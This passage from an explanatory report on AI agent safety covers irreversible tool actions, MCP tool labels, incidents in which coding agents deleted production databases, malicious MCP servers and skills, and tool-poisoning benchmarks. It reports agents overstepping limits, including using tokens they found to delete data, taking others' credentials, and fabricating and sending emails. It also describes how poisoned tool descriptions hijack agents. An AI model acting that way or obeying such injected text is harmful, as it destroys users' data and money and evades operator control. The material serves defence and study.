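The shares are rough because the classifications are drafts made with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, also with AI assistance, only 75 stayed the same and 67 changed to a harder class.

An agent can restore the exact earlier state only if somebody recorded that state in full, the agent has permission to write it back, and nobody outside the system has seen or acted on the change. A sent email fails the last condition even if the agent can delete its own copy. Publishing private data and deleting data that has no backup are also irreversible. A wrong refund is at best hard to recover, because the shop depends on the customer to send the money back.

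Even a successful undo can erase work that others did after the agent acted. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and a person then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's mistake and the person's work. Merging the versions kept the later work, but a person had to resolve the conflict when both edits changed the same line. In a database test, an agent created a table and a user then added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but it also erased the user's row.

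A safer undo first checks that nobody has changed the record since. If the agent cancelled order A-1042 by mistake, the repair could be:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET status = 'delivered', version = 9
WHERE id = 'A-1042' AND version = 8;
```

The database increases the version number with every change, and the cancellation produced version 8. If somebody has edited the order since then, the command finds no matching record and changes nothing. When Waghmare and Sufi tested a similar conditional command, it preserved later changes to the same row in both trials.

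*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always roll an agent's context back to an earlier point, but can only partly reverse what the agent did in the world. If the harness restores a conversation from before the refund, the model has no record of having paid and may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a system, ACRFence, that keeps a separate log of irreversible actions to prevent such repeats. The log helps only if the system correctly identifies which actions are irreversible.

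### Labels for destructive and repeatable tools

MCP lets a server label its tools, which could help a harness decide when to retry a call and when to ask a person first. The payment company might label refund_order like this:

```json
"annotations": {
  "readOnlyHint": false,
  "destructiveHint": true,
  "idempotentHint": false,
  "openWorldHint": true
}
```

The first label indicates whether the tool only reads. The second indicates whether its changes can be destructive or only add something. The third indicates whether repeating a call with the same arguments is safe, and the fourth whether the tool deals with outside parties. According to an article on these labels by Model Context Protocol (2026), the values above are also the defaults, so a harness should assume that an unlabelled tool can make destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and deals with outside parties.

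Many servers provide no labels. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) tried to start 400 randomly chosen servers. The 195 that worked had 2,766 tools, and 58.8% of those tools had no labels.

The labels that do exist may be wrong. The Model Context Protocol article warns that "an untrusted server can lie," and a server could label a tool read-only and still delete files. A wrong idempotentHint could cause a double refund, because the harness would treat the call as safe to retry. Even a trustworthy server may label refund_order idempotent because the tool accepts a key, but the label then holds only if the harness reuses the same key when it retries, since a new key would change the arguments.

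The labels also can't express whether a change is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi used a fixed rule to convert the labels into their five classes, and the result differed from their own draft classification for 118 of 481 tools. The rule classed no tools as compensable, because no combination of labels means that.

Most applications ignore the destructive label when deciding whether to ask the user for approval. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 open-source applications and developer kits that connect models to MCP tools. In 39 of them, marking a tool destructive made no difference to whether an ordinary call needed approval. Some asked about every such call, and most asked about none.

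The MCP specification requires applications to treat a server's labels as untrusted unless they trust the server, so the shop can keep its own list of which tools are safe to repeat. To check refund_order, a developer could send the same call twice with the same key to a test version of the payment system and count the payments.

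## Incidents: valid calls that destroyed data or exceeded the task

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent sent one well-formed request with a valid credential, and the server carried it out. In several of the most damaging failures on record, the call likewise passed every mechanical check and did exactly what the tool's makers designed it to do.

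Such calls have two main causes, and some incidents involve both. One cause is a false belief about the target, such as mistaking a production database for a test copy. The shop's agent would make this kind of error if it cancelled order A-1042, thinking it was a test order. The other cause is an overeager action, a step that the agent takes to finish its task but that the user did not authorise. An example is searching the shop's files for a manager's password after the payment system rejects a refund. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* makes the same distinction and calls the first kind "honest mistakes". Clearer labels on the target can prevent a false belief, but they do little to stop an agent from acting on the right target without permission.

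### The PocketOS deletion

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the loss a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate set-up for testing. According to Crane, this is what happened:

1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch.
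2. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. It searched for a credential that would let it do this and found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It used the token to send Railway a deletion request.
5. Railway deleted the volume at once. The volume held the production data and its backups.

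The deletion took nine seconds. The core of the request was a single line:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

Nothing in this line shows that the volume held production data. The agent sent the request from the command line, a general tool that accepts any text, instead of using a dedicated deletion tool with a description and a warning label. A schema check on its input therefore could not distinguish this command from a harmless one.

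When Crane asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. If that is true, the incident had both causes, because nobody had asked for a deletion and the agent was wrong about what it was deleting. But the model wrote this explanation afterwards, in answer to a reproachful question, and it may not describe what produced the call. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to be sceptical of details from the chatbot.

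The reply also quoted a rule from the agent's instructions against destructive commands that the user hasn't requested. Crane takes this as proof that the agent knowingly broke its safety rules. But the rule names only commands for git, the version control system, so it covers deleting a storage volume only by analogy.

#### Which credential, and what it allowed

Reports differ on which credential the agent used and how it deleted the backups. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent used a key for Amazon's cloud and then deleted the backups in a separate step. Abdelwahab, in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and Crane both describe a Railway token and a single deletion, and they print the same command. Their agreement is good evidence because their companies were publicly at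 odds.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token's limits. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers and that users have asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that customers can restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment. This one covered the whole account, and he concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. But none of the restrictions he lists limits which operations a token can perform. A token created to manage domains and restricted to the production environment could probably still have deleted the production volume.

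#### What PocketOS lost

Crane wrote his post before Railway had recovered the data, while PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. Customers arrived at rental firms on Saturday morning to collect cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway later restored the database, and Abdelwahab says PocketOS has all its data back. Crane apparently didn't know that Railway keeps a second set of backups elsewhere for disasters. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the outage lasted 30 hours and that the data was recovered two days after the deletion. The lasting harm was therefore probably the outage and the manual work, rather than the loss of three months of data.

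Several safeguards could each have prevented the loss or made it trivial. Railway's dashboard already delayed volume deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but its API did not. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that the API now has the same delay. PocketOS could have stored the token where the agent couldn't read it. Crane also wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, unlike typing "DELETE" into a box.

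### A production database in the wrong field

In July 2026 a developer rebuilding parts of a personal website connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's production database. The developer allowed the agent to run commands and repair the database's structure on its own, according to a Russian report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026). The title, which means "The database has been destroyed. I am to blame," quotes the agent.

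The agent ran a command of this form:

```
prisma migrate diff ... --shadow-database-url <production database>
```

Prisma is a tool for managing database structure, and this command compares two versions of that structure. To do so, Prisma can replay the project's past changes in a disposable "shadow" database, which it first wipes. The agent entered the production database's address in the field for the shadow database. Prisma cleared all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from outdated files. The tables for blog posts and API keys disappeared completely because those files didn't include them.

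Headlines reported that the agent had mistaken production for a test environment. The command is equally consistent with the agent knowing which database it was targeting but not knowing that Prisma wipes whatever is at that address. In either case, the agent acted on a false belief. The action is harder to call overeager than the one at PocketOS, because the developer had asked for repairs to the database and had granted the access.

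The site lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 comparison set-ups, and its users and reviews. The developer could recover most of the content from backups and other sources. This account appears to rest entirely on the developer's own Reddit post. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) lists three reports, but one is that post and the other two retell the story. The database dates the incident to 28 July, but one retelling places it in early August.

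Using a separate copy of the database for the repair work would have prevented the loss, and a safer tool might have too. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking, and that the documentation can only warn people not to set their real database as the shadow database. Madden works for Prisma and is promoting a new version that needs no shadow database, so he has a reason to call such losses "tool failures" rather than agent failures.

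Madden's explanation of why warnings fail is still useful. When an older database tool stops before a dangerous step, its error message often names the option that overrides the block, such as "--accept-data-loss". A person may read this as a reason to pause, but an agent trying to make the command succeed can read it as the next instruction. Madden links this to a user's report that a request about one field ended with 87 tables deleted.

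### Deleted files and single witnesses

TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported on 25 September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a developer's live project in 103 seconds. At about 470 files per second, a person watching the screen would have lost thousands before reacting. The story comes from one Reddit post, which its author has since deleted, so outsiders can't easily check the count or the command. It is also unclear from the figures alone whether the agent had the wrong folder or took a step that nobody wanted.

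In July 2026, several developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files or databases. One of them, Shumer, acknowledged using full-access mode, in which the agent works directly on the user's computer, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. OpenAI's Sottiaux attributed deletions in this mode to an honest mistake, in which the model tries to redirect HOME, the setting that gives the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, and then deletes the personal folder instead. Deleting its own temporary files would have been ordinary cleanup, so the model appears to have misidentified the target.

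*Critical Bug Report* is a similar report from a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The user describes asking for help with an administrator access problem and then finding the whole database empty. The agent explained that it had tried to reset a password. This is also one person's account, and the cause comes from the model's own explanation.

### What the laboratories recorded themselves

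Model developers have better evidence because they can read their own agents' logs. Anthropic keeps an internal log of agent misbehaviour and has published three examples from it. One agent deleted branches (parallel versions of a project) from a shared git server. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. A third attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, though the first agent had also misread an instruction.

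More cases appear in system cards, the reports that companies publish on a new model's testing. The table combines examples Anthropic adapted from its log with cases from its Claude Opus 4.6 system card and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

| What the user asked for | What the agent did | Where it went too far | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clean up old branches" | It issued a delete for all remote branches that matched a pattern | The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine | Anthropic |
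| "Cancel my job" | It picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it | The job could have belonged to somebody else | Anthropic |
| Open a pull request on GitHub | It found and used another person's access token | It could have asked the user to log in | Anthropic |
| Delete three named virtual machines | It couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others | Work on one of those machines may be gone | OpenAI |
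| Keep a data pipeline running | It copied stored credentials from one machine to another | The user had not authorised it to look for credentials | OpenAI |

In most of these cases, the agent ran into an obstacle or a missing detail in the request, guessed how to proceed from what was readily available, and had enough access to act on the guess immediately.

The Anthropic system card is relevant to the PocketOS incident because it covers Opus 4.6, the model involved. Before its release, Anthropic's staff had seen the model acquire credentials irresponsibly. Besides using the GitHub token, it had found a token for the messaging service Slack and used it to post in a public channel from the user's account. In another case, it stopped every process the user was running instead of only the one it had judged to be broken. It also used an internal feature by changing a setting whose name included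 a warning that anyone using it for other purposes would be fired.

### How often models overstep in tests

These anecdotes come from hundreds of observations by staff, which don't show how often such incidents happen. Anthropic therefore built new tests for Opus 4.6, and the results depended on the setting. In more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios, the model was more careful about destructive actions than Opus 4.5. Adding instructions to check with the user made it noticeably safer.

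In the other setting, Anthropic gave the model impossible tasks in ordinary programs with windows and buttons. Opus 4.6 was overeager more often than earlier models, even when its system prompt discouraged this. When asked to forward an email that didn't exist, it sometimes wrote one from invented information and sent it. When asked to tag an issue in a missing code repository, it created both the repository and the issue. Impossible tasks give a model more occasion to overreach than ordinary work does, so this test probably overstates how often the behaviour occurs in daily use. But it does show that a model can be careful about deletions in one setting and still overreach in another.

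Claude Mythos 5, a later model, still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, according to Anthropic's June 2026 system card. Analysis of the model's internal states indicates that it represents these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. If that is right, clearer prohibitions would not be enough to prevent such actions.

The first of OpenAI's two tests for GPT-5.6 places a user's unsaved or unrelated changes in the agent's working files and checks whether the agent finishes its task without overwriting them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites, but the two models scored the same when the test also required completing the task.

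The second test is closer to real use:

1. OpenAI takes recorded sessions in which its employees used coding agents and cuts each one off at some point.
2. The old and the new model both continue from that point, with simulated tools in place of real ones.
3. A monitoring model grades the result for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4.

Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. OpenAI suspects this is partly because the newer model is more persistent. The simulation was fairly realistic. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 42% of the time, and 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart.

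The trend reversed in the next generation of models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In tests of browsing and office work, OpenAI also found it significantly less likely to lose data, make unauthorised transactions or get around controls. Each company tests its own models with its own methods, so these results can't be used to rank Anthropic's models against OpenAI's.

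### Bad judgement or too much access

Commentators disagree about what to blame for the PocketOS loss. *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, blames human design choices, above all excessive access and backups that the same API could delete. Abdelwahab admits that the token was too powerful but also blames the agent for treating deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

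For PocketOS, the token's access explains more of the loss than the model's guess does. If the token could only have managed domains, the company would have lost nothing, whatever the model guessed. An operator can also restrict a token in advance without predicting what the model will do. The same reasoning applies to the Opus 5 case, since the agent could have repaired a copy of the database. Always blaming the operator is less fair. The website's developer granted access deliberately, but Crane didn't know what the token could do, and nobody gave the token to the agent.

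A difference in permissions, however, is unlikely to explain why Astra drew half as many flags as Sol on simulated tasks from the same company. Restrictions also help less when the task requires a dangerous permission. The user with the virtual machines wanted the agent to delete machines, and the shop's agent has to be able to issue refunds. Even with a credential that covers only this customer's orders, the shop's agent can misjudge whether the customer meant the lamp or the whole order, so the shop depends on the model's judgement or on a separate review of the call.

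### Why incident counts are not failure rates

The largest count of such cases comes from the security company Cyera. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with a Claude model, and reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system harmed an organisation without an outside attacker. Deleted data or code accounts for 65 incidents.

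These numbers can't show how often agents fail, because a rate also needs a denominator:

```
failure rate = harmful calls / all calls that could have done such harm
```

Nobody knows how many calls agents have made that could have deleted something important, so the 65 deletions can't be converted into a failure rate. If there were 10 million such calls, the rate would be one in about 154,000. If there were 10 billion, it would be one in about 154 million.

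The number of incidents is uncertain too. Halamish and Tokarev believe that they see only a fraction of the cases, since companies keep quiet about small losses or never notice them. The press reports dramatic deletions, but not small errors such as a shop refunding €83 instead of €38. The study describes one such quiet error, in which a user asked Claude Code to close one cryptocurrency position and it moved nearly the whole available balance, about 1,446 units of a dollar-linked currency, into another account. This case also relies on the user's own report.

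The study's categories raise further doubts. It assigns 59 incidents to poor access control, 22 to exposed data and 137 to real-world damage. These add up to 218, more than the study's total of 188. Some incidents may belong to more than one category, but the study doesn't explain the difference. Its examples of damage to organisations include a user's report of a wiped Windows drive and robotaxis that stopped and stranded their passengers. Cyera sells products that protect companies' data, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

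The study found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which Halamish and Tokarev link to the spread of coding agents. More users would produce more incidents even if each call had become safer, and greater press interest would also raise the number of recorded cases. The timeline therefore cannot show that agents are getting worse.

Public collections also count incidents differently and repeat early errors. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) counts many users' losses as one incident. Railway says it recovered all of PocketOS's data, but the AI-written summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports significant data loss, and Halamish and Tokarev write that some data was permanently lost.

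Even a lab's own collection can have this limitation. Anthropic tested its automatic reviewer on 52 real overeager actions it had collected from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. Such a set can be used to test whether a safeguard catches known mistakes, but not to estimate how many mistakes nobody noticed. To estimate its own failure rate, the shop would have to compare each refund in a random sample of all its refunds with what the customer had asked for.

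## Malicious and compromised tools

In the incidents described so far, the tools came from honest developers. An attacker can also write a tool, take over someone else's, or break into the company that hosts one. The shop could then lose data or money even if its agent makes every call correctly.

Suppose the shop gets its send_email tool from an outside developer's MCP server. The developer publishes the code as a package, which appears in a registry (a public catalogue of packages or tools). The shop installs the package, the harness loads the tool's definition into the model's context, and the developer later releases updates. An attacker can interfere at each of these stages, or at the company whose machines run the agent.

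| Stage | What an attacker can corrupt | What could happen to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing | The code, or the system that builds the package from it | send_email sends a copy of every message to a stranger |
| Listing | The tool's name and apparent publisher | The shop finds an imitation and takes it for the original |
| Installing | The installation script, or the install command that an agent writes | A script reads the shop's payment key before anybody uses the tool |
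| Loading the definition | The description and parameter schema | A sentence about emails changes where the agent sends them |
| Updating | Any of the above, after the shop has checked the tool | A tool that passed review in May steals data in June |
| Hosting | The keys stored alongside the agent | The attacker issues refunds without using the agent at all |

### Why an agent's supply chain is different

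A program's supply chain is all the outside code and services it depends on. Ordinary software has most of the weaknesses in the table too. But an agent's model also reads the description of every tool it has loaded, whereas an ordinary program never acts on its libraries' documentation. A hostile description can therefore influence the agent even if the tool's code never runs.

The descriptions from all connected servers also share one context. Text from a parcel-tracking server can change how the agent uses the payment company's refund tool, even though the two servers never communicate. The programmer Willison warned in April 2025 that a malicious server could override or intercept calls meant for a trusted one.

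A shop that runs a package on its own machine can decide when to install a new version. If the server runs on somebody else's machine, its operator can change the code and the descriptions at any time, without the shop installing or approving anything.

### A trusted name on the wrong package

Li and colleagues found that many tools share names such as send_email, so a tool's name is weak evidence of who made it. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a classification of attacks on MCP systems, defines name squatting as a malicious server registering a tool under a trusted tool's name or a deceptively similar one. An attacker can also describe the tool as the most accurate or as recommended for every task, which exploits the same sensitivity to wording that affects how agents choose between honest tools.

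The best-documented imitation is postmark-mcp, a package on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. Postmark delivers email for other businesses' software. According to the security company Koi, a developer copied Postmark's official MCP server and published it on npm under the same name. The name was available because Postmark had not published its server there. The developer used a real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects.

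The Postmark-MCP package worked properly for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16, which appeared on 17 September 2025 according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, added a single line of code that blind-copied every outgoing email to the developer's address.

If the shop had used this package, its agent would have written a correct call to send_email and received a normal confirmation, but the email would have gone to the developer as well as the customer. The extra address would not have been in the model's call, so neither a schema check nor a person approving the call could have detected it. Koi advises users to look for the address in their email logs.

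It is unclear how many emails the developer collected. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and estimated that about 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through the package. This estimate rests on guesses about how many downloads led to active use, and Koi sells a product that blocks such packages. ThaiCERT reported just over 1,643 downloads in total. OSV, a public database of software flaws, listed the malicious version as malware nine days after its release, in *MAL-2025-47604* (2025). The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi asked about it, but copies already installed continued to work.

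### Package names that a model invents

Coding agents often install packages themselves, which gives attackers another way in. Suppose a developer asks an agent to add PDF invoices to the shop's website:

1. The model writes a command to install a package with a plausible name that doesn't exist.
2. The registry returns an error, and the agent tries something else.
3. An attacker who has put similar requests to the same model notices that the name keeps coming up, and registers it.
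4. The next agent that writes the command installs the attacker's code, which may run during the installation.

Security researchers use the term slopsquatting for attacks that register package names invented by models. It resembles the older trick of registering common misspellings of popular packages, but the mistake comes from the model, so everyone who uses that model may make the same one. The attack depends on the model inventing the same names repeatedly. Lee and colleagues' renaming experiment suggests that invented tool names follow common patterns, and invented package names may do so too.

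If an agent invents a package name, checking that the package exists helps only until an attacker registers that name. After that, the installation succeeds instead of failing with a harmless error. A list of approved packages is safer because it excludes names that nobody has reviewed, though someone has to maintain it.

### Malicious skills

A skill is a folder of written instructions for an agent, often with scripts that the agent can run. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI support skills. A malicious skill can attack through its scripts, which usually run with all the permissions of the user who installed it, or through its instructions, which go to the model.

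In January 2026 Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two community registries that index public code without vetting it. They searched for malicious ones as follows:

1. Pattern matching, with help from a language model for the written instructions, flagged 4,287 skills.
2. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and recorded its network traffic and file access. Of these skills, 762 did something suspicious.
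3. Two researchers reviewed the 762 by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious.

Researchers reported 157 malicious skills to the registries, which removed them all. One presented itself as a calculator but opened a connection that gave the attacker control of the user's machine. A single attacker had produced 54.1% of the malicious skills, mostly by using a template to imitate known brands.

The 157 malicious skills are 0.16% of the collection, but the true share is probably higher. The researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and each run lasted at most 60 seconds, so they would have missed any attack that started later.

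Other registries can be much worse. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco finding that attackers had planted more than 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, a registry for the OpenClaw agent. These made up about 20% of the registry's skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analysed 703 malicious ClawHub skills and traced most of them to a few large campaigns. The risk of installing a random skill therefore depends heavily on the registry and on whether a campaign is under way.

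Most of these skills did what malicious packages have long done, such as stealing passwords. But a skill runs while an agent is working on a user's task, and *MalSkillBench* points out that attackers can disguise malicious actions as part of that task. For example, they present reading a password as setting up a login, or collecting files as synchronising the agent's context.

### Hostile descriptions

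Tool poisoning is a form of prompt injection that puts hostile instructions into a tool's description or schema. The text reaches the model before any tool runs. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) identifies three parts of an effective poisoned description: a trigger condition, the harmful action, and a plausible reason for the action.

Suppose the shop adds a parcel-tracking server, and the description of its tracking tool contains an instruction to send all customer emails to an attacker's address instead, presented as a technical requirement. When the customer asks for a refund for the lamp, the agent calls refund_order correctly, then uses the shop's own send_email tool to send the confirmation to the attacker. The tracking tool never runs, so a log of its calls would be empty.

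Poisoned tool descriptions seem to work much better when they include a condition for acting. Wang and colleagues took hostile texts from another test, which places them in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. These texts named an action but no condition for taking it, and they almost never worked. On the small model Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, they succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for texts written as poisoned descriptions.

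#### What MCPTox measured

MCPTox contains 1,348 test cases built on 353 real tools from 45 MCP servers. In each case, the model receives the server's real tools, one poisoned tool and a harmless request. An attack succeeds if the model writes a call to a real tool that does what the attacker wants. The table gives the success rates of the three types of attack, averaged over 20 model set-ups.

| Type of attack | What happens | Success rate |
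|---|---|---|
| Direct request | The user asks for something the poisoned tool claims to do, and the agent makes a harmful call to a real tool | 36.7% |
| Background rule | The user asks for something else, and the agent makes an extra, harmful call first | 26.7% |
| Changed argument | The agent makes the call the user wanted, with one argument changed | 46.7% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed argument is hard for a model to notice because the call still fits the request. Attacks succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, at a rate of 72.8%. Models almost never recognised an attack and refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in fewer than 3% of cases.

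The Qwen3 models were more vulnerable with reasoning turned on. Attacks on the 32-billion-parameter model succeeded 58.5% of the time with reasoning and 23.7% without it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to stronger models being better at following instructions, including an attacker's.

#### Newer models

Some newer models resist tool poisoning far better. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 18 models in July 2026, combining each with 12 set-ups (11 frameworks for building agents, and OpenAI's programming interface without a framework) and 45 attacks. The tools actually ran. An honest server offered tools for reading files and sending web requests, a malicious server supplied poisoned definitions, and a folder contained a planted secret. Another server stood in for the attacker's and recorded whatever reached it.

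| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newest models did much better in the test than their predecessors, but Mistral Large 3 did much worse than Mistral Large 2, so upgrading to a newer model may not help. In four of the ten runs in which Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it identified the prompt injection and then carried it out anyway.

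Overall, 22.9% of attacks succeeded, but the successes varied in severity. The planted secret is known to have reached the attacker's server in 255 runs, or 2.8% of those scored. In another 487, the agent contacted the server without delivering the secret. In most of the remaining successes, the agent passed the attacker's web address to a tool on the malicious server, but the tool only recorded the call in this test. A real attacker's tool could have forwarded any data it received, so 2.8% probably understates the danger. The 22.9% also includes 290 runs in which the agent only read a file it shouldn't have.

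In MCPTox, 70.9% of the attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-R1, but only 3.6% did in the newer study. These results are hard to compare because the studies used different attack texts and definitions of success, and perhaps different versions of the model. Shaikh and Montaruli also note that the models' training data may have included similar attacks, since the newer study's attacks build on published techniques. Attackers who adapt their text to a particular model may succeed more often than these fixed texts did.

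#### What the frameworks contribute

None of the frameworks checks tool descriptions for hostile text, and attacks succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time in eight of them and in the set-up without a framework. The lower rates in Pydantic AI and AG2 were side effects of other design choices. Pydantic AI does not load two tools with the same name, which blocked the 14 attacks that reused a trusted tool's name and reduced its rate to 16.6%. This rule would not stop a malicious tool with a slightly different name, such as send_emails. AG2's rate was 4.6% because the framework rarely completed the outgoing call, even though the model requested it.

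Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of the MCP software kit replied that applications should review tool calls, and LangChain replied that its library is supposed to pass tool descriptions on unchanged. Microsoft replied that the attacker must already control a server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes servers as trusted. The attacker does need to control a server, but postmark-mcp shows that people install servers from attackers. The developers of a general-purpose library also can't know which publishers a shop trusts, so in practice the shop has to decide which servers to trust.

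### Changes after approval

A tool can be harmless when the shop approves it and malicious a week later. Security researchers call this a rug pull. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) points out that MCP has no built-in way to tie an approval to a particular version of a tool's description.

The harness can make this connection itself by storing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes:

```
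on approval:         approved = hash(name, description, schema)
on each connection:  if hash(current definition) ≠ approved,
                     withhold the tool until somebody reviews it
```

Shaikh and Montaruli recommend this check but have not tested it, and none of the frameworks they examined performs it. It would catch a tracking server that adds a rule about emails to its description after approval, but not a change like the one in postmark-mcp, where the new line was in the code. A shop that runs the package itself can detect a code change by also hashing the package, but it can't do this for code on someone else's server. The check also flags every harmless correction to a description, and reviewers who see many of those may stop reading closely.

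### Valid signatures on malicious packages

Attackers can also take over an honest developer's release process. On 11 May 2026, attackers compromised 42 packages from TanStack, which makes widely used tools for web developers. The malicious code was a self-spreading worm that reached more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral, according to SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for secure software builds.

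The attackers exploited a misconfigured workflow in GitHub's build service and took a token from the build machine's memory. They used the token to obtain valid attestations, which are signed records of how and where a package was built. Anyone who checked these records would have correctly found that the packages came from TanStack's usual build system.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* reports that the security company StepSecurity believes the packages met Level 3 of the SLSA standard. The SLSA project disputes this because the build platform lacked the isolation that Level 3 requires. Both agree that the attestations were valid and the packages were malicious. A signature on postmark-mcp would not have helped either, since it would only have confirmed that the package came from the developer who was stealing the emails.

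### When the host leaks the keys

An agent also depends on the company that runs it. Developers often store keys for AI models, databases and payment services in environment variables, settings that the host passes to a program when it starts. In October 2026 an attacker stole such variables from Railway, the company that had hosted PocketOS's database. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, describe the start of the attack, and TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* summarises the later steps:

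1. At 07:28 UTC on 20 October, the attacker used an unknown flaw to escape partly from the isolation between customers' builds on a shared machine, and read a credential belonging to the build servers.
2. Railway had intended this credential only for build work, but an internal system for scheduling tasks accepted it too. The attacker used it to read records of other builds, some of which contained customers' variables.
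3. The credential also gave access to a copy of Railway's internal code. There, the attacker found a faulty authentication set-up and used it to get temporary cloud credentials.
4. These led to a database of encrypted customer variables and to the information needed to decrypt them.

An alert reached Railway's engineers six and a half hours after the first break-in. They replaced the stolen credential that evening, but the attacker already had the code and didn't lose access until 09:24 the next morning. Railway estimates that the attacker decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000.

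Railway believes the attacker wanted to steal keys for AI models and sell them. Whoever used the stolen keys ran up about $740,000 in charges, according to TechRadar. Railway has promised to cover whatever the AI providers don't refund.

If the shop's agent had run there, the variables might have included the key to its payment system. Anyone with that key can send refund requests directly to the payment company, bypassing the model, the schema check and any approval step in the harness. The only remedy is to replace the key, and Railway told all its customers to replace theirs on the day it disclosed the breach (Cooper (2026), in *Security Disclosure*).

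Railway considers the attack part of a series against hosting companies. Attackers had stolen customers' AI keys from the Taiwanese host Zeabur in August 2026, according to the OECD's *Zeabur Cloud Platform Breach Exposes AI Service API Keys, Causes User Losses* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Developer tooling provider Vercel discloses breach that exposed some users’ data* (2026) reports that an April breach at the hosting company Vercel began with Context.ai, an outside AI product for automating business tasks.

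### What each defence proves

The common defences answer different questions about a tool, and none of them alone can establish that it is safe.

| Defence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | The shop is running the version it chose | Whether that version is harmless |
| Signature or attestation | Who published the package, or which system built it | Whether the publisher is honest and the build system secure |
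| Registry review | Reviewers found no problem when they looked | What they missed, and what changes later |
| Component inventory | Which packages and versions the shop uses | Whether any of them is malicious |
| Scanning | The tool matches no known warning sign | New wording, and behaviour that appears only at run time |
| Isolation | The tool's code can reach only certain files and services | What it does with those, and what its description does to the model |

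Pinning would have protected a team that stayed on version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp, but a team that first installed the package a week later would have pinned the malicious version. Pinning also delays security fixes, so someone still has to read about new releases and decide when to update.
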